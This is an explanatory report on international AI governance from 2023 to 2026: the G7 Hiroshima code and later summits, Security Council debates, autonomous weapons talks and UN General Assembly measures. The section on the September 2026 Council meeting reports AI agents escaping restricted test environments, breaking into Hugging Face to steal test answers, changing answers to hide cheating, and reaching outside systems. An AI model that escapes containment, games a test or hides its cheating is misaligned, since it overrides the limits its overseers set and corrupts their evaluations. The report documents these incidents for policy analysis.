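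All four objections are accurate. The code's defenders mostly do not deny them, but argue that loose wording was necessary for agreement and that the code is useful anyway. The Government of Japan has explained that the texts are somewhat abstract so that people with different perspectives could accept them. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs its council on AI strategy, considered the amount of detail they did include a great achievement. He also valued the speed. The G7 reached agreement in seven months, whereas the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021.

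The code gave governments and companies a shared list of subjects, and everyone who fills in the OECD's questionnaire gets the same questions. A common vocabulary is one claimed benefit, but Ema and colleagues found that companies meant different things by words as basic as "safety", "quality" and "transparency". The OECD has passed on a proposal for a glossary. Awareness of the framework is also limited, as about half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of it but not in any detail.

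So far, G7 members' policies have shaped the code more clearly than the code has shaped national law, although supporters expect it to do that too. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the code as building on policies that G7 members already had. The OECD's analysis of the first reports showed that companies emphasised EU legislation as a source of their AI governance, according to Hersey (2025) in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*. Japan passed its own AI law in May 2025, and some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed that spring hoped that a report under the code might one day help to satisfy national reporting rules, which would give companies a practical reason to take part.

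The evidence is better for effects inside companies. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing a report had got departments talking to each other and clarified who was responsible for what. The OECD and Bogen and colleagues heard similar accounts. These gains are modest but believable, since the interviewees had little reason to invent them and some complained about the questionnaire in the same conversation. Other companies had mostly rearranged information already public. None of the three studies compared what companies did before and after they adopted the code, so it is impossible to tell whether the code led any company to test a model more thoroughly.

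The OECD concluded in its summary of the first reports that transparency was becoming "a norm, not an exception". Saeri and colleagues looked for any public acknowledgement of AI risks by 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62 percent of the top 1,000 had made none by early 2026. Most of those companies do not develop AI, so this finding tests the OECD's claim about norms more than it tests the code. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out companies that were not listed on a stock exchange.

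Another article, the OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, compares the reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks. The comparison is too generous, because regulators require banks to publish those figures and can punish them for false ones, while the reports under the code contain few figures.

Climate reporting is a better comparison, and Saeri and colleagues use it to argue that voluntary disclosure can lead to compulsory reporting. Companies first reported their emissions in inconsistent ways. A task force recommended a common format in 2017, and governments later built on it when they made reporting compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European competitors. The Hiroshima framework could be an early stage of the same process, but the British cuts came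 after reporting became compulsory, and companies could measure their emissions in tonnes.

Bogen and colleagues recommended some steps in that direction, such as minimum expectations for each answer, more numbers, and a clear statement of which parts of a report an outsider had audited. They also suggested that governments consider good reports when they buy AI systems, which would reward companies without a new law. With version 2.0, the OECD concentrated on making reports easier to write and attracting more organisations, and it still publishes reports without checking whether they are true.

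## Did the G7 keep AI safety as a priority after 2023?

The G7 did not keep safety at the centre of its AI work after 2023. In 2024 its leaders wrote mainly about jobs and following up the Hiroshima code, and in 2025 about getting businesses and governments to use more AI. The G7 returned to the dangers of frontier models in 2026, focusing mostly on cybersecurity and who may use American models. By November 2026 its ministers had discussed losing control of AI, but the group had not agreed on any new duties for developers.

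| | Apulia, 2024 | Kananaskis, 2025 | Evian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the leaders wrote about AI | Passages in a long communiqué | A separate statement, "AI for Prosperity" | Mainly a paragraph in a statement on economic growth |
| Main concerns | Work, reporting under the Hiroshima code | Adoption by small firms and governments, energy | Financial and cyber risks from frontier models |
| Who had to follow up | Labour ministers, the OECD | Digital and industry ministers | Finance ministers, central banks, cyber experts |

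### Apulia, 2024

Pope Francis spoke about AI at Apulia, the first time a pope had taken part in a G7 summit. He asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons and argued that human dignity depends on people keeping control over the choices AI programs make. He also worried about judges relying on software to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. These concerns resembled those in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and had little to do with testing frontier models.

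The leaders' own text was more practical. They asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI in the world of work, which the ministers adopted that September. They also backed the OECD's plan to monitor the Hiroshima code through voluntary reports, and wanted a "brand" to identify organisations that took part. Rapson had recommended that the leaders commit specific sums to safety research and give tasks to named international bodies, and the OECD's role matched the second recommendation.

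Italy's ministers had set similar priorities in March. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed training for small firms, AI in the public sector, and a hub to support AI projects in developing countries, especially in Africa, among the main points of their declaration. The Apulia summit therefore kept the Hiroshima process going but added little to its content.

### Kananaskis, 2025

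The Kananaskis statement focused instead on the adoption of AI. Its main initiatives included a roadmap to help small firms adopt AI and the GovAI Grand Challenge, a competition to overcome obstacles to using AI in government. TECH7, a group of technology industry associations from the G7 countries, welcomed both. The leaders also asked for a plan on AI's energy demand.

Ministers followed up in Montreal that December with the G7's *Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which presented measures that companies, business associations and governments could take to help small firms use AI. A broader declaration by the G7 ministers (2025) opened with economic competitiveness and prosperity. The UK government's summary page, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025), lists its subjects as AI for growth, quantum technologies, a competitive digital economy and secure supply chains,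 but does not list AI safety.

The G7 also dropped the word "safe" from its description of the AI it wanted. In 2023 it called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but in Montreal its ministers wrote of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI. This change proves little by itself, but it fits the G7's other texts from the year of the Montreal meeting, including the leaders' statement, in which few commitments dealt with risks.

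Adoption and energy displaced safety in the leaders' statement, but specialist groups within the G7 kept working on narrower safety problems. The G7's cyber expert group, which brings together officials from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, published a statement on AI in the autumn of 2025. According to Britain's finance ministry, it encourages governments to monitor new systems and deal with the cybersecurity risks they may pose (HM Treasury, 2025). In mid-May 2026, a separate working group of national cybersecurity agencies published a list of the minimum information that an inventory of an AI system's components should contain, so that users can find weaknesses quickly (G7, 2026). Germany and Italy led the negotiations over the list.

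### The ministers' declaration of May 2026

France put security back at the top of the digital ministers' agenda. When the G7 ministers (2026) met in Paris on 29 May, they listed "Promoting Secure AI" first among their four priorities, ahead of adoption, the resilience of the digital sector and children's safety online. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) gives the first heading as "AI safety", although the ministers did not use that term.

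The ministers recognised that AI systems may have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that hostile actors could use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They praised the revised reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. They also planned talks on making methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare, which would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group of government testing bodies had previously called itself a network of AI safety institutes.

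This was more than the ministers had agreed in Montreal, but less than the Hiroshima code. They did not mention models that copy themselves or escape human control. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks. Even the declaration's section on secure AI covers cancer detection, African start-ups and government purchasing. They promised small firms a tool to assess how ready a business is to use AI.

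Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that AI's effect on the environment was a point of disagreement with the United States, and that the final text covered it only in terms of energy consumption.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days before the Evian summit, the American government barred non-Americans inside and outside the United States from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press report *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (ABC News, 2026), this forced Anthropic to suspend the models for all its customers, including Americans. Bitter describes an order to suspend the models outright, but in the Associated Press account the order applied only to foreigners.

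The government cited national security without specifying the concern. It may have shared the fear of cybersecurity experts, who worried that attackers could use Mythos's ability to find flaws in computer code, the purpose Anthropic had developed it for, against banks and other targets. However, President Trump also called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company, The National reported, so it is hard to tell how much the order was about the models and how much about the company. Uljan Sharka, who heads the Italian AI developer Domyn, blamed Anthropic rather than Trump for the order because the company had advertised how good its models were at finding weaknesses.

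Other G7 governments took it as a warning about their dependence on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on the way to Evian that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that the episode showed a need to diversify. Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that countries could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position" if someone cut them off from advanced models.

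### Evian, 2026

The leaders met about a dozen technology executives over a working lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, along with executives from Meta, Salesforce and smaller AI companies. At least one company came from each G7 country and from India. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) describes the lunch as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company heads at a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville, France, in 2011.

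The lunch created no institution, and the executives did not agree on what governments should do. *Évian 2026* (2026), a brief from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, reports that Amodei and Hassabis favoured closer coordination among democracies, access for allies to the best models, and tighter export controls on China. Altman preferred common technical standards and testing, involving a wider group of countries and organisations.

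Much of the discussion was about access to American frontier models. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), a Reuters report, said the leaders were considering a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the models. The partners would use them to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), which also carried Reuters' reporting. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that access was in America's interest too because the two sides' financial systems are connected. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology's potential to be available to all countries.

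A trusted-partner scheme could improve safety if it let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. But it would neither require companies to test their models nor prevent them from releasing dangerous ones. It would also leave the American government free to decide whom to trust.

The G7 leaders put little of this in writing. In their statement on growth, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI with regulators, banks and technology companies. They also asked the cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", which was close to what the group had been recommending since the previous autumn. They encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to the G7's existing groups. They set no deadline and did not ask for a report.

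It is less clear what the G7 leaders promised on evaluating models. Bitter quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing "artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems", but doesn't name the document, and the passage is not in the growth statement. The mention of algorithmic systems would fit the leaders' call on children's safety online, which deals with the systems that recommend content to young users. If the passage comes from there, it is weak evidence that the leaders agreed to test frontier models.

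President Macron went further at a press conference afterwards, where he described a planned "platform" on which democracies would set common standards for AI and share what they learned about security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He wanted better regulation of frontier models to keep them away from authoritarian governments and from people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. Ministers were to finish the work in September. This was Macron's account of what the leaders had agreed, and none of their nine statements was devoted to the plan.

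### What the compliance scores show

According to Kirton, G7 members have complied with their AI commitments at an average rate of 74 percent, and the United States at 76 percent. For the AI, quantum and other digital commitments made at Kananaskis, average compliance was 91 percent and US compliance was 84 percent.

These percentages overstate how many promises members fully kept, because the G7 Research Group counts a partly kept promise as 50 percent. If members at least partly kept every promise, an average of 74 percent would mean that they fully kept about half, and 91 percent would mean that they fully kept about four in five.

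The group also assesses only some of the promises. Most of the AI promises at Kananaskis were about adoption, so governments could score well by doing what they wanted anyway, such as helping their own companies. The scores don't show whether a promise changed a government's plans, or whether AI became safer as a result.

Compliance scores also do not predict how governments will treat each other. Kirton published the American score of 84 percent four days after the order that cut America's allies off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The leaders' requests at Evian will be hard to grade, because a few meetings between finance officials might satisfy them.

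### What has happened since Evian

In September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would make sense to have a "technology stability" organisation modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had raised the idea with his G7 counterparts that day. The new organisation would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). BNN Bloomberg also reported that warnings about AI's risks to humans had caused alarm around the world in the preceding weeks.

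All the G7 members, including the United States, took part in the digital ministers' follow-up meeting, held online on 20 October. The main account of the results is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026). France issued a chair's statement on frontier models that describes the risk of misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as in May. It also describes risks from the models themselves, including unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control.

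The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's development, including before release, and saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents. Responsibility for frontier AI is spread across four G7 groups, which deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. One option was a dedicated high-level group to connect them, especially if something serious happened quickly, but the ministers did not decide to create it. A chair's statement is the host's summary of a discussion, so it commits the other governments to less than a joint declaration would.

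Macron obtained firmer promises outside the G7. On 9 November he hosted a meeting in Paris where governments and companies signed a declaration that cites both the Hiroshima process and the Evian lunch. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch government, commits signatories to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promise to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, which goes beyond the Hiroshima code.

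The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) at first listed six governments, including Canada and France. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone soon joined, bringing the number of G7 countries to four. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, so a company could publish its test results and release the model anyway.

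There is less evidence of follow-up on the trusted-partners scheme. In mid-July Bitter wrote that Macron expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models. Neither the Paris declaration nor the Japanese account of the October meeting mentions the scheme.

### Competition or security?

Li (2026) argues in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* that the G7's debate has moved past regulation and safety pledges to a struggle over who can use the most powerful systems and whether governments can switch them off. A lot of evidence supports this view. The leaders made more promises on AI at Kananaskis than at any other summit, and most were about using AI. At Evian, the Europeans lobbied for access while planning their own computing centres, and several of the AI companies at the lunch attended partly as national champions. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez,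 came to look for partners for "sovereign AI" in the other G7 countries.

Safety moved back up the ministers' agenda in May, two weeks before the American order. Mythos may explain this, whereas competition does not. Kirton writes that the model shocked all the G7 leaders because it revealed how vulnerable their military, government and private computer systems were. Even a government that wants to win the AI race has reason to worry about a model that can hack its banks. The wish for access also does not explain why ministers discussed loss of control in October, because that danger would exist even if only trusted partners used the models.

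The G7 largely turned to competition in 2025, then returned to safety as a security problem in 2026. Its safety agenda was narrower than in 2023. It focused first on hackers, terrorists and hostile states, and only later on what models might do on their own. Bias and threats to democracy, which the Hiroshima code also covers, received less attention, though Macron raised AI's effects on democracy at Evian.

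G7 leaders have also committed to less than their ministers have discussed. Of the ideas proposed, Canada's board and the high-level group would do the most to check developers, but both were still only proposals after the October meeting. If France has not set up the group by the time its presidency ends on 31 December 2026, the decision will pass to the United States, which did not sign the Paris declaration.

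## How did AI come before the Security Council?

AI reached the Security Council because Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each used a month as Council president to hold a meeting on it. The first, in July 2023, was about AI in general. At the fourth, in September 2026, ministers heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computer systems that summer. The Council has taken no decision on frontier AI. Separate UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

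### Autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties agreed on non-binding principles. Brazil's ambassador later read one of them to the Security Council: humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

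The parties to the Convention decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can stop a proposal. This keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the weapons that matter. But the rule also lets a country that wants to keep its options open block new rules indefinitely.

In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that governments should finish negotiating a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war. Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. That December the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among those against, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on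 these weapons in New York. The same month it adopted a resolution on other military uses of AI by 159 votes to 2, and it has since set up recurring talks on these. In 2025 the United States, which had voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, joined Russia in opposing the third.

Guterres's deadline fell at the Convention's review conference in November 2026. In a video message, he asked delegates for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. About 100 countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding, Løvold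 (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Their talks will continue until 2028.

Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the result to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Løvold also name the United States.

The parties moved forward slightly, since their previous mandate had been to formulate only "elements of an instrument". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". He is probably right, because Russia can block the instrument in 2028 as easily as it blocked negotiations in 2026. Guterres had wanted governments to finish the negotiations in 2026, but on 24 November of that year he was still urging them to start.

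The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons might also stay out of a ban negotiated this way.

### The first meeting, July 2023

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, opened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. He said AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. All 15 members spoke during the meeting, which lasted a little over two hours. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates sent junior ministers, and diplomats based in New York spoke for the other members.

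China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, pointed out that his country had raised AI earlier, at a 2021 Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. Council members can host these informal meetings without putting the subject on the Council's agenda.

Guterres said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already widely available to the public, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, unlike nuclear material, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity and named as models three bodies with very different jobs, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. He wanted the new body to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and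 run whatever monitoring system governments agreed on. As a first step, he promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

The two outside speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark said governments could not leave the development of AI solely to companies, and compared building today's systems to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". He called for governments to invest in testing, not for a treaty or an agency, because no standards existed for checking frontier systems for misuse or safety flaws. Without such standards, he said, companies would always know more than the officials supervising them.

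Yi Zeng doubted that current systems were truly intelligent and said people should never trust them to make decisions in place of humans. He also thought AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He wanted humans to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons and proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI.

Zhang supported a central role for the UN in coordinating AI governance. He wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", but also wanted each country to regulate AI in line with its own conditions. He criticised "exclusive small clubs" and technological barriers, a complaint that could apply to American export controls. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described voluntary domestic guidelines and promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He did not endorse a new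 UN entity, but he welcomed discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or groups that misuse AI to undermine peace.

Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the meeting should be held. He said that the choice of the Council was "not obvious" and that Britain's concept note had no concrete arguments linking AI to peace and security. He preferred expert discussions in existing forums, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and warned against duplicating them. Three years later, Russia stopped those talks from becoming negotiations. Polyanskiy also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. He said he had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace, and claimed that its answer supported his view that the connection was artificial. The answer he read out began with a statement that AI "can pose certain threats" and listed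 cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

Friendlier governments also had doubts. Brazil thought it was too early to view AI mainly as a security matter, because most of its effects would come from peaceful uses. It considered the General Assembly the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana said that all UN members had an equal stake in the rules. Mozambique went further, saying that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk.

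### From general risks to frontier models

| Date | Host and chair | Outside briefers | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain, foreign secretary | Jack Clark, Yi Zeng | Opportunities and risks in general |
| 19 December 2024 | United States, secretary of state | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Benefits, cyberattacks and surveillance |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea, president | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Military AI and international rules |
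| 23 September 2026 | France, foreign minister | Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models |

The American meeting was more optimistic than the British one. According to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken began with AI's potential to help develop medicines, predict disasters and improve batteries, then warned that it could make cyberattacks more destructive and help repressive governments target journalists. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was well known for doubting that AI could wipe out humanity. Britain's representative thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance.

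In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate, in which states outside the Council can also speak. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, reported that he compared AI to the nuclear weapons that had preoccupied the UN's founders. Guterres called AI a "double-edged sword" and repeated his call for a weapons treaty by 2026, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The United States by then had a new administration and a different position. Michael Kratsios, now head of the White House's science and technology office, opposed international oversight of AI with the words "totally reject", NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Five years earlier, he had made much the same objection to giving the Global Partnership on AI power over standards.

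### The heads of AI companies, September 2026

France called the fourth meeting after a summer of incidents. Between 9 and 13 July, according to France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access got around their restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health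 statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reported.

Barrot said that the incidents had happened despite both companies' promises to make their models more secure, and that governments would be naive to think they knew about every incident. Security Council Report, which follows the Council's work, described the meeting as the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

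Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, told ministers that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of human control. Altman, of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Amodei, of Anthropic, said AI could be a risk to all of humanity if people managed it badly. Delangue, head of Hugging Face, thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a few companies and everyone else.

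Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports most of their requests below, and Stanciuc reports Bengio's call for licensing.

| Briefer | On incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting system | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
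| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify promises; common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | More open-source AI |

All four wanted better incident reporting, which makes it the easiest place for governments to start. They disagreed on bigger questions. Bengio wanted a licensing system that would let a regulator refuse permission for a model. Delangue wanted to spread AI more widely through open-source tools, but nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. He also warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human were frightening the public. Bengio acknowledged the suspicion that the companies' warnings are marketing, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. The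 companies had said they would slow down if competition allowed it, and Bengio replied that they were already able to.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were also due to brief the Council, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). Only the four speakers above appear in Xinhua's reports, so the Council apparently did not hear from any Chinese developer.

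The governments' answers, most of which Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, had little in common:

- **France** said AI's abilities should not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control the risks, and wanted common rules and a global governance mechanism under the UN.
- **Britain** said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and companies transparent, and that the large benefits would come only with regulation in place.
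- **The United States**, again represented by Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", he warned.
- **China** asked for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. It also wanted shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).
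- **Russia** agreed that humans should control AI, but said each state should decide on the controls for itself and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus.

Russia's position had barely changed since 2023, while the American position had hardened. France's concerns had changed the most. In 2023 its ambassador had spoken mainly about peacekeeping, cyberattacks and disinformation, and had not mentioned AI escaping human control.

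### Why has the Council not acted?

The United States opposes global governance of AI and Russia opposes supranational oversight, so either would probably veto a Council resolution that created an inspection body. No member appears to have put such a draft to a vote.

Weaker texts are difficult too, because a formal statement by the Council's president needs the agreement of all 15 members. When Slovenia organised a joint statement on AI at the end of 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* noted on 11 September 2026 that members had reportedly held tense talks that month over references to technology in a statement on terrorism.

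Article 39 of the UN Charter also requires the Council to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can give orders. The July break-in is hard to fit into these categories because OpenAI's software attacked another company during a test, and no government had ordered it. *Aware but Unwired*, a report published by the Center on International Cooperation two weeks before the French meeting, argued that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose responsibility members could establish. It found that members had done little to work out how Article 39 applies to AI.

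Members could overcome this obstacle if they agreed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered every state to cut off funding for terrorists. In 2004 it ordered them all to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. It did not need a particular state to blame in either case. France made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That reasoning applies better to people misusing AI than to AI acting on its own. The permanent members also shared an interest in stopping terrorists, whereas the United States and China are competing to build the most advanced AI.

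Members disagree about the Council's mandate for different reasons, which makes a compromise harder. Brazil and Ghana wanted a forum in which every country has a say, so moving the discussion to the General Assembly would largely meet their concern. It would not satisfy the United States, which objects to global governance in any forum. So far the Council has discussed AI under its general agenda item on maintaining peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the permanent members do not agree enough to create a separate item or a new Council body.

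### Is it useful to debate AI without deciding anything?

Barrot describes the September meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irreversible". It is hard to believe that the effort is irreversible when the United States has reversed its position since 2023. Four debates have not brought the United States or Russia any closer to accepting international oversight.

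Still, the meetings gave governments information and commitments they might not otherwise have had. Elected members without a leading AI company of their own heard directly from the people building the most powerful systems. Altman told the Council that companies need strong evidence of safety before they build a system, and governments can now hold OpenAI to that public standard. He also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

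It is harder to show that the debates have led to action. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the French meeting, but outside the Council. France also organised the Paris declaration on AI safety that November, but might have done so without the debate.

The Council held another debate on 24 November, this time on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate its risks and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that wars had become testing grounds for AI that helps choose targets, and that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, mentioned mass drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan, according to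 Kilani's *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Much of the discussion returned to the military uses of AI that diplomats had argued over since 2014.

One practical result was an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security, which first met six days before that debate. Yi Zeng had proposed something similar in 2023, and the Center on International Cooperation had listed the lack of regular access to technical expertise first among the Council's five weaknesses on AI. The group cannot make binding decisions, but if it keeps meeting, members will be able to follow the subject without waiting for a Council president who wants to discuss it.

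## What did the General Assembly adopt in 2024?

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, the first drafted by the United States and the second by China. Presidents and prime ministers then approved the Global Digital Compact in September. None of the three texts legally binds states or limits what AI developers may build. The Compact went furthest, because governments promised in it to create a scientific panel and hold a regular dialogue on AI. Experts whom Guterres had appointed in October 2023 also recommended the panel and the dialogue, along with five other measures that governments mostly weakened.

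### The High-level Advisory Body

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for 12 months. He chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI; Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extreme risks from AI; Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis; and Yi Zeng, who had briefed the Security Council that July.

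The members did not represent their employers or governments. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and held more than a hundred discussions online. More than 500 experts joined their 18 sessions on specific topics, about 350 answered a survey on risks, and organisations and individuals sent more than 250 written submissions.

The body's interim report, published in December 2023, proposed five principles and listed functions that international governance might need, but left the choice of institutions for later. The principles were that AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop together with rules on data, connect governments with other groups, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The body kept them in its final report, published on 19 September 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). Almost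 any government could accept these principles, so they did little to settle what the UN should do.

The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), has seven recommendations. It represents what the members called a "majority consensus", so not all of them necessarily agreed with every point. They recommended:

- a scientific panel, which would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, publish quarterly digests on AI for development, and write extra reports when new risks emerged
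- a policy dialogue twice a year, at which governments could also tell each other about AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle
- a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems
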